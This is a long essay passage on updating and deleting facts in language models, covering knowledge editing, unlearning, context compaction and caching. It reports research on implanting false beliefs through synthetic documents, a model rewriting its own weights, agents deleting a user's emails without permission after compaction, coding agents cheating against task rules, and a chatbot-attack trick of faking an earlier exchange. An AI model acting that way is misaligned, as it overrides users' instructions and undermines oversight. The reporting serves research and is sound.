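Most of the inflation came from giving the model information about the right answer during the test. As the model predicted each word, the usual procedure supplied the correct preceding words of the answer, so one mistake could not lead to another. It also cut the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid what came afterwards, such as a name repeated over and over, or "April 1st" followed by the claim that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". With no instructions in the prompt, letting the model stop by itself reduced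 ROME's success on Llama 3 8B from 95% to 48%.

Successive edits did more damage. When Yang and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B separately for each question, ROME succeeded on 69% of questions, but after 1,000 edits to the same model it succeeded on 0.1%. Across all methods and three models, the average success rate after 1,000 edits was about 9%. A simple fine-tuning method called FT-M did best, at 40.5%, but it badly damaged answers to unrelated questions.

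Papers on some newer methods report success on a much larger scale. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports a success rate of 87% after 15,000 edits to Llama 3, with 78% on rephrased questions and almost no effect on unrelated ones. AlphaEdit's success rate in the same comparison was 2%, so its stability in Ren and colleagues' experiments doesn't extend to every setting. *MEMOIR* also reports 99% for GRACE, which succeeded on only about 2% of questions when Yang and colleagues scored free answers, so the 87% probably comes from a more forgiving test. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance over 2 million edits, but its model-graded evaluation covered fewer edits.

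### Repeating the edits

Some of the researchers who had exposed the inflated scores also found stronger evidence against premise 4. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) noticed that editing studies had been training a model on one fact until it learned it, then moving to the next and never returning. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole training set several times.

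Returning to the ordinary procedure raised FT-M's success on 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B from 75.3% to 99.7%, and on rephrased questions from 67.2% to 91.8%. Success with AdaLoRA, another fine-tuning method, rose from 3.8% to 90.5%. With the one-at-a-time procedure, later edits had overwritten earlier ones. By the end of training, the model's success had dropped to 51% on the first fifth of the facts but was 96% on the last fifth. Updating on small batches also harmed general ability less than updating on one fact at a time.

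Editing worked in almost any layer, in line with Hase and colleagues' finding. The researchers' final method, LocFT-BF, usually trains a single matrix in a late layer. It handled 100,000 edits without reducing the model's general ability, and in separate tests it worked on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Rephrased questions were still a weakness in some cases. On one dataset, FT-M with the better procedure scored 99.9% on the edited questions in Qwen2.5 7B but 35.4% on rephrased ones. The comparison of procedures also did not test implied facts, which caused most of AlphaEdit's problems.

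For facts that arrive one by one, Yang and colleagues suggest adding each to the accumulated set and fine-tuning again. This is feasible because the training is light, but somebody has to keep a list of current facts outside the model, replace Lind with Duarte on that list, and rerun the training. The list is a small database, and the weights become a copy that has to be refreshed from it, much like the materialized view in Kim and Ailamaki's comparison. The strict form of premise 4 is therefore too strong, since a developer can change many facts in the weights, but the authoritative record is still the list outside the model.

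### Fine-tuning on new documents

Editing methods start from a question and its answer, but news of an appointment usually arrives as a document, such as a press release. A developer can fine-tune the model on the document by continuing next-token training, which makes the document's text more likely. With LoRA, this training changes only two small added matrices, $B$ and $A$, and the layer uses $W + BA$ in place of its original matrix $W$.

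A single press release is poor training material. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed hundreds of appearances to store a fact efficiently, and repeating the same sentences mostly teaches the model to reproduce those sentences. In synthetic document fine-tuning, developers instead have a language model write many documents in which the new fact is true, such as news stories, interviews and reference entries, and train on those.

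Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply such facts become embedded, which they call belief depth. They checked whether an implanted fact affects answers several logical steps away, such as rough numerical estimates that depend on it. They also challenged the model directly and had it scrutinise its own answers. They then used linear probes, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal vectors, to check whether the model represents implanted facts the same way as genuine knowledge.

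Facts implanted by training on synthetic documents often passed these tests, while prompting and direct weight editing did not implant facts deeply. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge about the world, which did not hold up when the model was challenged and which the probes could distinguish from genuine knowledge. A change of chief executive is plausible, so it should be among the easier facts to implant. However, the method implants false facts equally well, and it requires a whole set of documents and a training run to make a change that a directory makes in one write.

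Training on new facts can also erase old ones. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They used a model with a memory layer, a large table of trainable vectors from which each token reads only a few. Their method trains only the vectors that the new text uses much more than ordinary pretraining text does, and freezes everything else, so vectors that serve many purposes stay unchanged.

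They compared the methods at the same level of new learning by measuring how much the model's score fell on Natural Questions, the search-engine questions that Roberts and colleagues had used. The score fell by 89% after fine-tuning all the weights, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. This large improvement supports the idea that interference comes more from shared weights than from a lack of space. But 11% is still a noticeable loss of unrelated knowledge, and the method only works on a model that has a memory layer.

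### Memory in added parameters

Instead of altering the original weights, a developer can put new facts in a separate set of parameters and attach it when the model runs. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models*, survey this approach. They write the original weights as $\theta$, the added memory as $\phi$ and new evidence as $z_t$. One operation $\mathcal{A}$ produces or updates the memory, and another, $\mathcal{C}$, combines it with the model:

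$$\phi_t = \mathcal{A}(\phi_{t-1}, z_t), \qquad y_t \sim p_{\mathcal{C}(\theta,\phi_t)}(y_t \mid x_{\le t})$$

Here $x_{\le t}$ is the text so far and $y_t$ is the model's output. The definition excludes ordinary fine-tuning of the full model, because no separate $\phi$ exists afterwards.

The survey sorts methods by where the memory enters the transformer and by whether it forms before or during use. In Doc2LoRA, a second network reads a document and, in one pass, produces a LoRA adapter (the pair $B$ and $A$) for the feed-forward layers. KBLaM turns sentences into keys and values that the attention layers can read. GradMem compresses a context into a few input vectors by running gradient descent while the system is in use.

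Such memories can save time when many questions are about the same material, because the model doesn't have to process the text again. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that memory kept as text is easy to inspect and revise.

Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, tested what happens when a fact stored in added parameters changes. In one example, a user prefers Boston and later switches to Seattle. They trained LoRA adapters for a frozen 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on dated facts. The model then received a question and a numerical encoding of the current time, with no other information about the dates. It was supposed to answer "Boston" for times before the change and "Seattle" after it.

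With the adapters, the model recalled 92 of 100 facts in one test. But on 62 pairs of questions about the times before and after a change, it never answered both questions in a pair correctly. The same model answered 59 pairs correctly with the full dated history in its prompt, and all 62 when software retrieved four dated records.

This test was demanding because the questions came seven days after a fact was recorded, an interval the researchers had deliberately kept out of training. It also required the model to remember the old value, Boston, which a system that only needs the current value could forget. But in an earlier comparison at intervals the model had seen in training, the better adapter still answered only 33% of pairs correctly, against 88% for retrieval that ignored records from after the time in question.

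In another experiment with 100 changes, Siavoshian and colleagues used an easier measure, comparing only the probabilities of the old and new values. The old value was more likely before the change in 99% of cases, and the new value was more likely after it in 94.8%. On its own, this measure would have given a very different impression, because a model can rank two given answers correctly and still produce neither.

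### A model that edits its own weights

In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model had improved itself without a training run. They gave Qwen3.5 27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to maths problems and a programming environment that blocked gradients and optimisers. The model could read its internal vectors, write new numbers into its weights and test the result a limited number of times.

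The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems by 6.6 percentage points. Before the edit, the model often failed because it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The edit added 0.5 to one setting in every linear-attention layer (some of the model's layers use this form of attention, which needs less computation), and fewer answers then reached the limit. In five of the first eight sessions with this procedure, the model withdrew its edit after testing. Smaller models from the same family either made no edit or damaged themselves.

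In the other experiment, the model partly repaired a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with very strong random noise, which reduced its accuracy on maths problems from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model inspected the copy and found a weight in that matrix 1,397 times as large as the typical one. It capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices, and accuracy rose to 33%. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55%. The repair also restored most of the copy's ability on image tasks.

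Neither experiment required the model to record a new fact. The edit for the maths problems changed how often the model finished its answers. The repair removed noise that had been drowning out the rest of the network, without restoring the original numbers in the damaged rows. The fault was easy to recognise once the model measured the right matrices, because the corrupted weights were enormous. An outdated fact about a chief executive can't be spotted this way, since the weights that favour "Pavel Lind" look as normal as any others. A fair test of premise 4 would be to give the model a press release about Duarte's appointment, let it edit its weights, and then ask it the four kinds of question from Ren and colleagues' experiments. Such a test is now worth running, because the results show that a model can find and test useful changes to its own weights.

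### Whether deleted facts return

Deleting a fact is harder to verify than changing one, because a model that stops giving an answer may still store it. Removing information from a trained model is called unlearning. A common method reverses ordinary training on the text to be forgotten, making that text less likely, while continuing ordinary training on other text to protect the model's abilities. Other methods train the model to decline to answer, or disrupt its internal vectors when the subject comes up. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen the text. Checking this directly requires training a comparison model without the text, which can be expensive, so researchers often use small models and text about invented people.

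A weaker test is to ask the model about the deleted fact and see whether it answers. Several groups have shown that a failure to answer is weak evidence that the fact is gone. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from models such as GPT-J. They looked for the answers in the models' intermediate layers and in their responses to rephrased questions. These attacks recovered supposedly deleted facts 38% of the time.

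Even rounding the weights can bring back deleted facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied unlearning methods that also try to preserve a model's usefulness. The models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, a routine step for saving memory, raised this to 83%. Unlearning had changed many weights so little that they rounded to the same values as the original model's weights.

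Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning to a set of facts, then fine-tuned the models on some of them and tested the models on the rest. The facts were independent, so learning some should not have helped with the others unless the weights still contained them. For facts learned in pretraining, the models regained 88% of their original accuracy. This is strong evidence that unlearning had mostly blocked access to the facts rather than removing them. All three studies are from 2023 and 2024, so their figures may not hold for the newest methods, but those methods should have to pass the same tests.

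Facts in separate modules are easier to delete. In another experiment, Siavoshian and colleagues stored facts about invented people in removable units. Removing some of the units reduced recall of their facts from 98% to 1%, the same as before the model learned them, while recall of the other facts stayed at 97%. This works because the original weights never contained the facts. If Duarte's employer had also appeared in the pretraining text, removing a unit would leave what the original weights had learned about it.

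European authorities have disagreed about whether the weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that they don't, because a model stores fragments of words and statistical relations between them rather than records about identifiable people. On that view Duarte could demand corrections to a chatbot's output, but the right to erasure would not apply to the model itself. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that authorities must decide case by case. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, deliberately or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. The Board's approach fits the technical evidence better, because what can be extracted varies with the model, the person and the method of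 attack. A Munich court considered a similar question under copyright law in November 2025, in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA against OpenAI. It held that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights count as a reproduction, even though the weights contain no readable copy of the text.

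## Supplying the memory state again at every turn

Since a single fact in the weights is hard to change without side effects, most systems leave the weights unchanged and put current facts in the context. Suppose a user tells a chat assistant on Monday that Ines Duarte has moved to Corvo Energy, and asks on Tuesday where she works. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding software has to send that fact again with Tuesday's question. A system's memory state is the set of facts it should currently treat as true.

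According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which programs call the Claude models is stateless by default. To continue a conversation, a program resends all the earlier messages, along with the model's last reply and the user's new message. The program can also make up earlier replies, and the model will continue from them because it has no other record to compare them with.

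OpenAI also describes each request to its models as independent and stateless. Both companies can store a conversation on their servers, so the developer's program only has to send the new message. The model still has to receive the older messages, and OpenAI bills them as input again at every turn.

### Four ways to fill the context

The simplest policy is to resend everything. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that Claude Code, a coding agent, resends its standing instructions, the user's project notes, and every earlier message and tool result. This loses nothing until the conversation outgrows the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call. It also keeps every outdated statement in the context, which can cause errors.

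When the window fills up, most agents switch to summarising, or compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the procedure in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Once the token count crosses a threshold, the software sends the model the whole conversation with a fixed prompt asking for a summary, which then replaces the conversation. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that anything the summary omits is permanently lost from the context, because the model writes each new summary from the previous one. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction usually removes 90 to 99% of the tokens, and that two runs may keep different details.

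Developers have some control over this. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes one option that keeps recent turns word for word and another that lets developers replace the default prompt if its summaries leave out something important. The service described in OpenAI's *Compaction* returns an encrypted summary that isn't meant for people to read, so a developer can't check whether it still mentions Duarte's new job. Some software prompts the model to save important facts to files before compaction. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a guide from an industry foundation, describes this in the open-source agent OpenClaw, and UK AISI's *Compaction* describes a similar warning in Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's software for testing models.

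A third policy is to include a short profile in every call. Claude Code loads a file named CLAUDE.md, where users write standing instructions, together with notes saved in earlier sessions. The software reloads this material from disk after compaction, so the model still receives an instruction in the file even if the summary omits it. But a profile has to stay short, and it can't help with anything that nobody wrote down.

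The remaining policy is to keep a full archive and retrieve whatever seems relevant to each new message. The search may miss the passage about Duarte's move on one turn, but it can still find it on a later one because the passage stays in the archive. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tests one such method, RECAP. With one model on a set of coding sessions, 70% of the steps from one turn to the next brought back at least one block of text that had been left out before. On a test of multi-turn conversations, RECAP's accuracy was 10 points higher than that of Codex-style summaries with one model and 31 points higher with another. It was also 20 and 41 points higher than that of resending everything. But the full conversations averaged only about 1,000 tokens, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would search months of history.

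### What each turn costs

If every turn adds 1,000 tokens and the software resends the full history, turn 1 processes 1,000 tokens, turn 2 processes 2,000, and so on. Over 100 turns, this comes to

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 1{,}000 \times \frac{100 \times 101}{2} = 5.05 \text{ million input tokens}$$

If the software instead sends a fixed 5,000 tokens at each turn for the memory state and the new message, 100 turns take 500,000 tokens, about a tenth as many as sending the full history. The two policies have used the same total at nine turns. After 1,000 turns, sending the full history has used about 100 times as many tokens.

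Prompt caching changes this comparison. In models of this kind, the vectors at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so when a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse the saved calculations for that part. The cache only speeds up the processing of text that the request must still include, so it is not a memory in the sense used here.

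Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the prices as of December 2026. Writing new text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back costs 0.1 times that price on most models, 0.05 times on Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.2. In the 100-turn example, the software writes 100,000 tokens to the cache and reads 4.95 million. For Fable 5.2 the total is equivalent to

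$$100{,}000 \times 1.25 + 4{,}950{,}000 \times 0.025 \approx 249{,}000 \text{ full-price tokens}$$

In dollars, leaving out the model's replies, the 100 turns cost:

| Model | Full history, no caching | Full history, cached | 5,000 tokens, rewritten every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.51 | $0.06 | $0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20.20 | $1.49 | $2.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40.40 | $1.99 | $4.00 |

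On the two more expensive models, resending the full history is cheaper than sending a compact state that changes every turn, as long as the user keeps replying promptly. By default the cache expires after five minutes without use, and the next request then has to process the full history again.

The match must also be exact from the beginning. Changing a word near the start of the context affects the vectors at every later position, so the provider has to recompute everything after it. If the memory state comes first and the software updates Duarte's employer there at turn 100, the provider has to process about 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000. Anthropic warns against ending the cached section with a block that contains the current time, because the developer then pays to write to the cache at every request and never reads from it.

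Keeping the state current therefore conflicts with keeping down the cost of supplying it. Claude Code preserves the cache by reading the main CLAUDE.md files only once, at the start of a session. Later edits have no effect until the user clears or compacts the conversation or restarts the program. If the file gives Duarte's employer as Halden Marine and the user corrects the file halfway through a session, the model continues to receive "Halden Marine" until then.

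A developer can avoid this by adding the correction at the end of the conversation, which keeps the cached part intact but also leaves the old value in the context. The developer can also put the whole memory state after the history and replace it at each turn. The history then stays in the cache, and only the state has to be processed again.

### When the supplied state is wrong

Suppose the model answers "Halden Marine" after the directory has changed to Corvo Energy. The software may have copied the entry into the context before the change and never read it again. Or the user may have mentioned the move earlier in the conversation, and a summary omitted or garbled it. Or the search may have missed the updated entry and selected other passages. A developer who logs the full context of each call can tell these cases apart. Rereading the entry fixes an old copy, but not a bad summary or a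 bad search.

Old copies are less of a problem if the system fetches facts when it needs them. The software gives the model a tool for querying the directory, and the model calls it to answer questions about Duarte. Claude Code handles files this way. A file's contents enter the context only when the model reads the file, and if the file changes later, the software adds a notice so that the model can read it again.

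Looking up a value shortens the time in which it can go out of date, but doesn't eliminate it. If the model looks up Duarte's work address for an email and the user sends the email the next day, the address may be wrong by then. A program can check the entry again just before it acts. Each lookup takes extra time and usually another call to the model.

A bigger limitation of live lookup is that something in the context must prompt the model to search. A question about Duarte's employer does this, but an instruction such as "don't contact Duarte before Friday" can't prompt a search once it is no longer in the context. Live lookup therefore suits facts that change, while standing instructions are safer in a profile that the software always includes.

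### The Knowledge Objects study

*Facts as First Class Objects*, from March 2026, compares facts kept in the prompt with facts kept in a separate store. The researchers generated fictional measurements of how strongly drug compounds bind to their targets, such as 47.3 nanomolar for compound DRG-0042 and target TGT-017. They put all the measurements into the prompt of Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked for individual values and counted only exact matches as correct.

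Sonnet 4.5 recalled the facts almost perfectly when the prompt contained between 10 and 7,000 of them. At two of the sizes, one of the five repetitions scored 97%. The largest set filled 97.5% of the model's 200,000-token window. The model also made no mistakes on 1,000 facts about gene mutations designed to be easily confused. At 8,000 facts, the prompt did not fit in the window and the request failed. A model with a million-token window would reach the same limit at roughly 36,000 facts.

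These questions were easy in that each had a single matching line in the prompt. When questions required two facts out of 500, such as finding a drug from its targets and then giving its potency, the model answered only 6 of 19 correctly.

Claude then compressed 2,000 facts, or 111,000 characters, into a summary of about 3,000 characters. Using only the summary, the model correctly answered 40% of 20 randomly chosen questions. For the other 60%, it replied that it didn't have the information, which is better than inventing values, but the summary had still lost those facts.

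With so few questions, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81%. The 40% success rate is also suspiciously high. The original text used about 55 characters per fact, so a 3,000-character summary has room for about 54 complete facts, or less than 3% of them. Even 800 bare numbers, which would be 40% of the total, would barely fit. A later experiment in the same paper gives figures that are easier to believe:

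| Compression | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| 2-fold | 25% | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 5-fold | 0% | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| 10-fold | 0% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| 20-fold | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Another experiment tested instructions instead of measurements. The researchers stated 20 project constraints once each during an 88-turn conversation, such as using Python 3.11 rather than 3.12 and allowing 7 retries rather than the usual 3. They then alternated compaction with more work. The model still had 91% of the constraints after one round of compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three, averaged over five repetitions. It replaced the missing constraints with ordinary defaults and gave no sign of uncertainty. When a measurement is missing, the model at least responds "I don't have that information", but someone has to remember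 the retry limit to notice that the model is using the wrong one.

The paper's alternative is a store of Knowledge Objects, which are records with a subject, a predicate, a value and a source. To answer a question:

1. A small model turns the question into a subject and a predicate, such as "DRG-0042, TGT-017" and "binding affinity".
2. Software converts the pair into a key with a hash function, which always gives the same key for the same input.
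3. The database returns the record stored under that key.
4. A larger model writes the answer from that record.

The store answered every question correctly at every size up to 10,000 facts, and 15 of the 19 questions that needed two facts. It also scored 100% in the compaction experiments, but this follows from the design, because nobody compacted the store. With unusual phrasing, 20% of lookups failed at the first step because the small model produced a predicate that didn't match the stored one. Petroni and colleagues described the same intolerance of paraphrase in conventional knowledge bases.

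Ordinary retrieval also scored 100% at every size, so the main experiment gives no reason to prefer keyed records. But on a set of 40 almost identical documents, exact matching on keys always ranked the right one first, while retrieval did so 20% of the time.

The researchers estimate that a question costs $0.57 with 7,000 facts in the prompt and $0.002 with the store, a ratio of 252. At 25,000 questions a year, that is about $14,200 compared with $56. These figures assume the full input price. Cached reads for Sonnet 4.5 cost a tenth as much, which would reduce the ratio to about 25 if the questions came close enough together. With Fable 5.2's cache discount, the ratio would be about 6. The store would still be cheaper, and the gap would still grow with the number of facts.

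### How far the losses depend on the summarising prompt

The researchers conclude that these losses come from summarising itself, not from any particular model. This must be right for heavy compression of unrelated facts, since no prompt can fit 2,000 measurements into 3,000 characters. It is probably wrong at 2-fold compression, because a plain list of compounds, targets and values would keep everything in less than half the original space. Opus kept 80% and GPT-5.4 kept nothing, which suggests that the result depends on how the model does the task. The researchers told Claude to preserve as much factual content as it could, but the paper doesn't include the prompt or compare it with others.

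Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did compare prompts in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They first tested an agent, running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, that reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete. The user had told it not to act without permission. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so a missing instruction alone doesn't explain all the deletions.

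Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 different instructions, one at a time, into the histories of chats, agent tasks and research tasks, mostly about 100,000 tokens long. On average, only 17% of the instructions remained after compaction. Switching between two developers' compaction prompts changed the rate by about 14.5 percentage points on agent and research tasks, and by 1.3 points in the opposite direction on chats. A prompt written to preserve such instructions helped, but retention on chats stayed below 40%. The chats were an unusually hard case because each history combined about 128 unrelated conversations. Extracting the instructions separately and attaching them to the summary worked best, preserving over 90% in all three settings.

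Newer models do better, though not consistently. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on tasks long enough to need repeated compaction. One task was to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. Every model received the same summarising prompt, which explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex still omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

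The cheating began before the first compaction, so the missing rules don't explain it. Task scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with the frequency of compaction. Salle and colleagues argue that this is because the agents could reread their own files to check their progress, whereas the rules existed only in the context. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. They omitted 6% of the requirements about what to build, but about 36% of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone.

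Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found larger effects on task completion in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped each one partway, and had one of 12 models compress the history to a tenth of its length. Continuing from the summary, the agent finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Part of the drop probably comes from a strict step limit, since a run that needed even one step more than the original solution counted as a failure. The coding histories also averaged less than 6,000 tokens, which no real agent would need to compress.

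The failures took two main forms. When a summary omitted completed work, the agent tended to repeat it and run out of steps. When a summary presented a tentative finding as settled, the agent was more likely to stop early with a wrong answer. For Duarte, the second kind of summary would change "may be joining Corvo Energy" to "works at Corvo Energy".

The effect of timing supports the explanation about files. In web research, where the evidence existed only in the context, success fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In coding, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because more of the finished work was already on disk. Chen and colleagues also restarted the coding agents with their files but no summary. At the three-quarter mark, these agents solved 71.9% of the tasks, about 14 points fewer than with a summary. At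 the quarter mark, they solved 66.7%, slightly more than with a summary.

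## Whether a model reads the current value from its context

Premise 5 is that if the software has put the latest value in the context, the model will use it when it answers. This is a safe assumption for a fact that appears once, but it is less safe if the context also contains older versions of the fact or if the weights encode a different answer.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a patient whose blood pressure is 120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. A database with a single blood-pressure field would end up holding only 125, while a context that includes the log holds all three readings. The earlier values can then get in the way of retrieving the latest one, an effect psychologists call proactive interference.

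### Why attention has no overwrite

As a transformer reads the log, each attention layer computes a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$ at every position and saves both. To answer a question, it computes a query vector $q$ at the last position and adds up the value vectors, weighting each by how well its key matches the query:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

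where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, points out that every saved entry takes part in this sum. Later readings can't change the vectors already saved for "120" (which is why prompt caching works), and no step deletes them. The three readings also have similar keys, since each follows the label "BP".

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, reduce this to a one-layer model in which the chance of copying a reading equals its attention weight. If $k$ old readings all have the same matching score and the current one scores $g$ higher, then

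$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{1}{1 + k\,e^{-g}}$$

With $g = 3$, the model picks the current reading 91% of the time when there are 2 old readings, 50% when there are 20 and 6% when there are 299, even though the current reading's score is the same in all three cases. Being the most recent also doesn't guarantee a higher score, because the usual way of encoding position can favour an earlier token.

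The same arithmetic explains how a model can recall thousands of unchanging facts and still fail on one that keeps changing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found single measurements among 7,000 almost perfectly, in a prompt that had only one line for each combination of compound and target. If the lines about other combinations each score 15 lower than the right one, all 7,000 together have about 0.2% of its weight. But 299 old readings of one patient's blood pressure match the question nearly as well as the current reading, and together they can easily outweigh it.

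A transformer may still succeed, because a real model has many layers, and the early ones could mark a reading as the latest, which would widen the gap. In the one-layer model, a gap of about 8 would be enough to pick the current reading 90% of the time against 299 old ones. Experiments would have to show whether training produces such a gap.

### Hundreds of updates to 46 items

Wang and Sun gave models a stream of updates to 46 labels, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each label received between 3 and 400 values in turn, mixed in with updates to the others, and the model then had to give the last value of every label. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates. The largest models still did fairly well at 400 updates, while all but one of the medium-sized models had dropped to about zero. (The one-layer formula gives an S-shaped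 curve on such a plot, with a nearly straight middle, so it fits this pattern reasonably well.)

Most of the wrong answers were older values of the right label. With few updates, models tended to give a value from just before the last one. With more updates, they gave values from much earlier in the stream, and with the most updates they increasingly gave values that had never appeared. The order of the updates also affected accuracy. When all the updates to one label came in one block, followed by a block for the next label, accuracy stayed near perfect up to some threshold and then collapsed.

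More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version of the test that kept the length constant. Every stream contained 46 labels with either 125 or 350 updates each, and only the number of labels in the question changed. Llama 4 Maverick scored nearly 100% when asked about two labels and under 5% when asked about all 46.

This rules out input length as the whole explanation. Old values alone can't have caused the drop either, because each label had just as many of them when Llama 4 Maverick answered correctly as when it failed. Much of the difficulty must come from having to report many labels at once. A nurse who asks for one patient's current blood pressure is much closer to the two-label condition.

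When Wang and Sun inserted the instruction "Forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the stream, accuracy at 100 updates per label improved by less than 10 percentage points. Wrong answers then clustered around the values just before the instruction, as if the instruction had drawn attention to them. Models could correctly explain that the answer was at the end of the stream, but doing so didn't improve their answers.

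A trick borrowed from attacks on chatbots worked better. The researchers inserted a fake exchange in which the user asks for all the current values and the assistant gives made-up ones, and then had the user announce a new task. With this false ending to the earlier task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. However, the model also gives less weight to everything before the fake exchange, including values that are still current.

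### First values and latest values

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, ran a similar test on 39 models. They also used 46 labels, with 3 to 300 assignments each, but asked for either the first or the latest value of each label. As the number of assignments rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% to 3%. Accuracy on the first value also started at 94% but fell more slowly, to 73% at 100 assignments and 25% at 300. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, with new material disrupting recall of old material more than the reverse.

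Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's accuracy at all levels into a score with a maximum of about 188. Every model scored higher on first values than on latest values. Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well on both, scoring 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values. The next-best latest-value score was 137.8. Claude models, including the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, had the top seven latest-value scores, so something about how Anthropic trains them or how the models format long answers seems to matter.

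Several of the other scores are hard to believe. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 recalled every first value at 300 assignments, but its latest-value score was only 22.0. The paper's formula gives exactly that number for a model that is always right with 3 assignments and always wrong with 10 or more:

$$100 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log_{10} 11 - \log_{10} 4\right) \approx 22.0$$

Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also scored 22.0. It is implausible that two reasoning models would lose track of every label after ten assignments when one of them could find the first of 300. More likely, they ran out of room to answer or the scoring software misread their replies.

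There are other oddities:

- GPT-5's first-value score of 186.4 is impossible given its reported accuracy of 38% at 300 assignments, which caps the score at about 182.
- Llama 3.2 3B recalled no first values with 3 assignments but 76% of them with 300.
- Five models from three companies have the same first-value score, 162.5.
- The comparison mentions a model with a 32,000-token context window, but a prompt with 300 assignments contains 13,800 label-value pairs, which could not fit.

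Errors by the software that read the replies probably explain part of the collapse. It found no value in 42.5% of the wrong answers on latest values that Chattaraj and Raj classified. They had excluded sessions in which the software extracted fewer than half of the answers, but that rule would not catch a reply from which it extracted the wrong text. At 200 or more assignments, sessions tended to score either above 85% or below 5%. Chattaraj and Raj attribute this to attention settling on either early or late values. But if each label suffered interference separately, most sessions should have scored somewhere in between. All-or-nothing results fit better with a problem that affects the whole reply, such as a cut-off prompt or an unexpected answer format.

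But faulty parsing can't account for all the errors, because another 56.1% were earlier values of the right label, as interference predicts. The parsing probably exaggerates the fall from 94% to 3%, but a fall is still credible, especially since Wang and Sun found one independently.

### Whether larger models resist interference better

The two papers disagree about the effect of model size. Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better. Size and context window length together explained 26% of the variation among 30 open models. Size accounted for nearly all of that, and context window length had no significant effect. Chattaraj and Raj found that size explained 49% of the variation in first-value scores but only 6% in latest-value scores, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that the results differ because their sample contained more mixture-of-experts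 models, whose total parameter counts overstate their effective size.

Many of their model sizes are also guesses. They list GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano at 2.5 trillion parameters each, although OpenAI sells them as models of different sizes. The three models' latest-value scores range from 21 to 109. A regression on such figures can hardly detect an effect of size. Wang and Sun avoided this problem by analyzing only open models.

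Chattaraj and Raj's own results for Llama models, whose sizes are public, mostly support Wang and Sun. The latest-value score rises from 1.0 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 57.1 at 8 billion and 87.1 at 70 billion, but falls to 57.2 at 405 billion. Within a family, size seems to help up to a point, but differences in training between families matter at least as much.

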